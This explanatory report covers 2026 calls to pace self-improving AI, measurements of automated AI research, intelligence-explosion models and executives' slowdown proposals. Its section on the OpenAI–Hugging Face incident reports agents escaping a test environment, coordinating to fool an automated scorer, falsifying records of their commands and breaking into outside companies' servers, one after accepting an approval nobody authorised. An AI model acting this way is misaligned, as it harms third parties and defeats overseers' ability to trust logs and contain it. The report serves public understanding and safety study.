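# Calls to restrict self-improving AI and automated science, and the dispute over who controls access to frontier AI

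## What do the calls ask to restrict, and how did they come about?

Calls to restrict self-improving AI are proposals to slow, ban or supervise the development of AI systems that can build better AI. They became prominent in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, said the industry needed to slow down, and more than a thousand employees of such companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Other scientists and campaigners want to ban some of these systems outright. Critics say the proposed limits would let the companies proposing them keep control of the strongest AI.

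### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. Someone who pays for the best version of ChatGPT is probably using one, but the same model will probably no longer count a year later. Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work of building better AI, from ideas and code to experiments and analysis. For example, an engineer might leave a group of AI systems running overnight to try twenty ways of making training cheaper and rank the results.

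Recursive self-improvement is the process in which improved AI systems work on their own successors and people do less with each round. A workshop that uses its lathes to make more precise lathes, then uses those to make even better ones, runs a similar loop, though machinists still do the designing.

The loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At that pace, the progress from the first ChatGPT in late 2022 to the systems of 2026 would have taken a few months. In their account, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds systems that enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model back to work almost at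 once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress can level off even as AI systems go on building their successors.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program on an ordinary phone already beats the world champion, and a superintelligence would be as dominant in law, engineering, medicine and political persuasion. Automated science is a more modest idea, in which AI systems carry out research in any field with little human direction. A pharmacologist might name a disease on Friday and by Monday have a literature review, a list of candidate drugs and a plan for testing them. This requires neither superintelligence nor self-improvement, so a rule against either might not cover it.

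### Four kinds of restriction

"Slowing down AI" can mean at least four different demands, though public debate tends to treat them as one. Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities without halting development, and applies to the companies that build frontier models. Prohibition forbids the development of a kind of system, usually until stated safety conditions are met, and applies to every developer covered by the law or treaty. A limit on particular research closes or slows one line of inquiry, such as work that could help make a pathogen more dangerous, and applies to whoever does that work, including scientists who build no AI. Gated access restricts the use of a finished model, or of one of its capabilities, to approved users, and applies to both customers and the company that must refuse those without approval.

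News reports can blur the differences between these calls. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) referred to a call by Anthropic in June "to slow or suspend development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described what Anthropic published that month as an argument that the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress if it kept compounding. Asking for the means to slow development is a weaker demand than asking for a slowdown. In their July 2026 statement, the employees likewise asked for the means to slow down but, as Nolan points out, did not ask any company to slow down now.

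Governments have already used one of the proposed restrictions, gated access. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Gated access does little to limit self-improvement, because AI companies use their new models internally first, as Chan and colleagues observe, and may use them to develop successors before any customer has access.

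### Earlier calls

The underlying argument dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he did not ask for restrictions. In the current version of the argument, an AI system needs to surpass humans only at AI research, not at everything, to start this cycle.

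The first call for a halt to reach a wide public came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year, but no leading company paused.

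Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of 2023 offered little to study: they could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree. The letter, however, called for the companies and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, which is close to what Amodei now proposes.

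In October 2025 another statement dropped the time limit and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Signatories included Bengio, Richard Branson and Prince Harry. According to Fortune (2025), they warned of dangers including economic displacement and threats to national security and civil liberties.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision) got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. OpenAI's main account of the incident is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote an outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,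 reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task on an isolated virtual computer and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove success. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

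On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a message on an internal service where other agents could find it. More than 50 joined in within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They almost immediately found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but kept working because they assumed the automatic scorer would also check their methods and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others ended their own runs early to collect information for what they called the "collective".

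The intrusion grew out of this project. About 700 agents took part, running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, working from over a thousand transcripts, concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents objected in their written reasoning. One noted that the task did not cover attacking an outside company and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. Some others declined to take part.

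Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, each time in a small trial. They also altered some logs, but the investigators did not see them succeed in rewriting the original transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the scorer. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is somewhat reassuring, but people investigating an incident depend on the same records.

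The damage was small. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure reported that the attackers had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign they had tampered with the public models the company hosts. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services and had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI platform. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

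Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, although the agents had been working without such filters. The staff then used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet during training. In early July, a security team that didn't know what the messages meant rebuilt the affected service, accidentally wiping them, and testing resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, the day they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in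 at Hugging Face, and that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure on this test falls more than a hundredfold under the public product's instructions and controls. If those estimates are right, the incident looks more like a failure to take available precautions than proof that nobody can contain such models, but OpenAI made the estimates itself, with hindsight.

METR's report has limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. The three investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They did not investigate the events in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI's account is the only source for both.

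### From July to November 2026

The incident changed what company heads were willing to say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of acceleration, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. OpenAI paused some of its training. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28 with more than 1,100 signatures, and in early August the US government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. OpenAI published its full account on August 26, calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that its largest planned training run of the kind that produced the misbehaving model was still on hold.

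The argument reached the general public in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay followed on September 12, and within a day Altman, Musk and Google's leadership had agreed with it. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, attributes the timing of the public attention partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to a new Anthropic report that users had tried to get help from its model Claude with research that could aid in building bioweapons.

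Six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices on September 29. It is titled "Accord on Super Intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not about superintelligence in the sense used in the 2025 statement. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) again rejects a pause but asks for legislation, including speed limits on self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had by then delayed training of its own.

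## How much AI research is automated, and how fast could progress become?

AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. An outside team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. People still set the direction of the research. Whether progress would keep accelerating without them depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much computing power is needed to test those ideas, and there is little public data on either.

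### What the companies count

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its later figure from a securities filing.

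Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. This estimate comes closer to measuring automated AI research because it covers more than programming. However, it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the percentage does not show which work Claude completed. If the other 74% includes deciding what to train next, people could still limit how fast research progresses.

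On September 6, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably speed up less, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

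*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, AI agents did three days of work for every day that a human researcher did. This does not show that research ran four times as fast, because agents are cheap enough to be given work that nobody would have assigned to a person, such as trying every variant of a minor setting. Three days of that work may be worth much less than one day of a researcher's.

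### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

An AI system can write 90% of the code without saving any time, if engineers spend as long describing what they want and checking the result as they would have spent writing the code themselves. Even if AI wrote all the code and coding took researchers no time, a researcher who used to spend half the day on it would get only twice as much done, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

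The amount of code is slightly more informative than the share. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, its researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of their time, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, then under a standard economic formula a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa found a factor of more than 2 under every formula tried. The calculation treats new code as equal in quality and concision to old code, which is doubtful when AI writes it, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

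People's own estimates are similar. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

A controlled experiment would be better, but the usual design no longer works well. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial with software developers gave unreliable results, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Developers who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understated how much AI speeds up their work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

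### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access. The details here come from a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, together putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models.

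METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing this with other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

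When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, part of the doubling would not be real.

AI may have caused only part of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. For the current acceleration, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74).

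Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score of any model had already begun growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. So benchmark progress can speed up after a change in training methods, even if AI isn't doing the research. METR's comparison period starts at about the time of that earlier speedup, so Anthropic's doubling came on top of an already fast rate.

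Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

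### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires two things. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than more compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets the assessment's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

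Anthropic's earlier public statement was more reserved. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

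The central estimate is about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. METR's figure also covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities.

Cotra argues that a doubling of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute supplied a third to a half of the earlier growth and has not sped up, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both human labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up, Cotra takes a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. Faster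 progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the current labour figure to perhaps 10, equivalent to giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own gain at about 12 times.

Estimates differ on how much labour productivity must rise to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that it would take a productivity increase about ten times as large as the one it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about 40 times, considers that far too high, and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. METR's finding fits the lower guesses better if the staff's twelvefold figure is even roughly right. The disagreement matters because, on Anthropic's old estimate, the company could have automated a great deal of research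 before progress changed much.

### What AI systems still fail to do

AI does less well in tests on ordinary research work than the evidence from inside the companies suggests. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

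They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious of the weaknesses for automated AI research, since a system that misjudges its own results will have trouble choosing which to build on. Both sets of findings can be right, however, because Epoch's tasks involve data and analysis rather than training frontier models, and Anthropic's engineers use Claude with people at hand to correct it.

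Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

These failures may not last. Anthropic reported in a June post that AI systems went from about 20% success to near the maximum score in fifteen months on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce results. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how much working time the tasks take humans. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues calculate that if this trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems would handle research projects that take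 humans several months.

This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the longest tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours, and METR does not use the test to estimate anything longer. Even an infinite score would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

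### A model of the feedback loop

Whether automation leads to an explosion depends on what happens after AI systems can do all of the research. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The largest AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

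The model they use comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software, which rises when a company finds ways to do more with the same computers. Let L be the amount of research labour, human or artificial. Software then grows at the rate

g = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is lower, they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain.

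While people do the research, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. Under full automation it grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replace L with a constant times A, and the formula becomes

g = (constant) · A^(λ−β)

The two effects now compete directly. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next and the growth rate rises. If β is larger, the growth rate falls, even though AI systems do all the work and grow in number every month. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady at exactly 1 and slows down below it. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it also has its dividing line at 1.)

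Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The paper's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for explosive progress. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

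An example in the paper's supplement uses the averages for the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Recent estimates suggest that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, successive doublings would take 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6 and so on, and nine of them would take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and improvements that now take a year would take about five weeks.

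The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the timing depends on the difference λ − β and on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes D months, the model implies that the pace reaches ten times its initial level after 0.9 · D / (1 − 2^(−(λ−β))) months. The first row below uses the supplement's values, and the same formula gives the other rows.

| λ | β | r | λ − β | First doubling | Time until pace is tenfold |
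|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 4.5 months | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 0.195 | 4.5 months | 32 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 9 months | 34 months |

All four rows have the same r, yet the longest wait is twice the shortest. The second row's λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the growth rate by 2.6. In the theory behind the model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same adds about half a year to the wait. If λ were lowered to 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would drop just below 1 and there would be no acceleration.

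Chan and colleagues list further reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. The data come from years in which companies also used rapidly growing amounts of compute, so some gains credited to better ideas may have come from the extra compute, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting authors on published papers, a rough proxy that could cause errors in either direction. Economists have tested models of this type on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates that an intelligence explosion would involve.

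### What could hold progress back

The formula already accounts for diminishing returns, through β. They are severe in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken ever more researchers. An r above 1 means that the automated workforce would grow fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns, for a while at least. Eventually r has to fall below 1, since software can't improve forever on a fixed set of computers.

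The formula leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may be its biggest omission. An AI company tests an idea by training models with it. If small models are enough to tell whether an idea works, a company can run many more tests as its software becomes more efficient. But some improvements show up only at large scale. Suppose a convincing test always takes one hundredth of the compute of a frontier training run. When frontier runs become ten times as large, a company with the same computers can run only a tenth as many tests, and millions of automated researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

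Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* As Chan and colleagues report, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More efficient software does not remove this obstacle, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it.

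Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may have little to teach a system that surpasses them. In mathematics and programming, companies have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training procedure and measure the result, but it suits biology less, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. A system could therefore improve quickly at AI research while its abilities in other fields lag. Ord makes a similar point about fields that have no clear way to score an answer.

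The evidence on tasks that resist automation is mostly theoretical. If AI does 95% of a job a thousand times faster and people do the other 5% at the old speed, the whole job gets done at most 20 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues (2026) modelled hardware as well as software in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* and found that automation could still trigger explosive growth if it advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite this result but acknowledge that no data show which tasks will stay hard to automate. Judging results and going beyond a first idea, where Epoch found failures, are reasonable candidates.

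Slow processes also limit how fast AI can improve, however clever the researchers are. A large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it matters more than most models imply. The formula above treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, so progress comes in steps.

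In the continuous model, an r above 1 makes growth infinite at a definite date, though nobody expects this to happen literally. In the stepwise version, growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many. If the generation time is fixed, growth stays finite over any finite period, because only finitely many rounds fit into it and each adds a finite amount.

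Growth can still be extremely fast under that limit. If each round takes three months and doubles the system's capability, capability grows sixteenfold in a year. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can shrink towards zero. He sketches a course in which progress accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, settles at a high but steady rate, then levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. The height of that ceiling is unknown. It could be far above human ability, or the process could stall early because of limits in the system that began it.

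The generation time also poses a problem for the worked example, in which software has to double in about two weeks by the ninth doubling. That would be impossible if each improvement required a new three-month training run. The example therefore works only with much shorter training runs, or with large gains from improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

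### Forecasts and the missing data

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) study the point at which AI alone would keep progress accelerating, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A software-driven intelligence explosion would have to pass this point. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that productivity gains from AI had not reached it, but that gains from newer systems were probably getting close. Both papers came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

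That assessment led some forecasters to predict much earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress and argues for slowing it. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. After METR's report, all six authors thought an AI system able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

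The dates vary with the method. Extending the trend in Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028 for the first milestone, and extending the company's automation figures gives late 2027. The group's main model gives February 2027 if the only speed-up entered is 1.7 times for November, and a later date if one also enters 1.2 times for May. The group could not determine why its earlier model had been so far off. Its new forecast relies more on METR's report than on any other single source, so if the true acceleration is nearer 1.3 than 2, much of the reason for the change disappears.

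Better data could narrow these differences. To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. To settle the compute question, they need to know whether the experiments that lead to real improvements are getting larger along with the frontier models. Ord adds that companies could report their generation times, separately for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures.

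Some of this data is starting to appear. On November 18, OpenAI published a second report in the series, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers the cost of its agents relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time, and the company's own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic has comparable data. It showed METR estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its research bottlenecks, but withheld them from the published report.

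## Which AI company leaders ask for a slowdown, and what do they propose?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, each published an essay arguing that AI companies cannot safely keep improving their models at full speed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Amodei and Pachocki want slower development, not a halt, and most of their proposals depend on rivals and governments taking part. Their companies promised much less on their own. Both said they would admit outside examiners, and OpenAI said it would hold back larger training runs "as needed".

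### The employees' statement

Amodei and Pachocki had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Its signatories ask only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't name any specific tools. A technical tool might let outsiders check how much computing power a company gives to experiments run by AI agents. A governance tool might be an agreed procedure for deciding when to slow down.

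The request is narrower than the title suggests because it covers only AI development that AI systems carry out. On a literal reading, it leaves out a company whose human researchers train a much larger model. The signatories write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", because automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They appeal to the US government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary could still sign, since the signatories ask only for the option of one.

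An early version of the website listed 1,171 names. A day after the launch, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave the total as 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. The list later reached 1,386 names. It includes Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Anthropic chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the AI startup Thinking Machines.

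About a hundred signatories added personal comments, and these differ more than the shared text suggests. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the future power of AI will require "unprecedented measures, such as the ones described here". He added that the effort has to be international and done well, since "a bad implementation can make things worse".

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. A company head who privately wants to slow down may keep racing if they believe no rival feels the same way, and a public list of names makes that harder to believe. Schulman also wants companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. If Sutskever is right that only an international effort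 can work, these voluntary designs would be at most a start.

Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that society might not be ready. He called for developing AI responsibly and thoughtfully, which does not commit any company to slowing down, and he did not discuss mechanisms for a slowdown.

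Less senior signatories were often blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also expects an intelligence explosion, but he wrote about capturing its benefits and managing its risks, with tools to pace "the riskiest capabilities before we need them". Gao wants to slow down now, while Sekhon wants the tools for slowing down to be ready. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies take the risk seriously, but weak evidence that they agree on slowing down.

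### Pachocki's reasons for slowing down

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 6, Pachocki went further than the statement. He wrote that results inside the company give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Scaling here means training with ever more computing power, which he regards as the main source of progress.

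Pachocki's first worry is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Companies mostly teach this behaviour in two ways. The first is to reward a model for following a set of written principles. This works well on average, but only if training covers situations similar to those the model will meet. Pachocki's example of its limits is the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against values OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. The second is to rely on examples of good conduct in the text the model first learns from. Later training on very hard tasks can weaken the effect of these examples, because the model learns to adapt its well-meaning thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's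 model.

The second worry is that OpenAI is losing its best means of noticing such failures. Its models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and researchers can read it to look for bad intentions. OpenAI has tried to reward or punish only the results, never the reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide such intentions.

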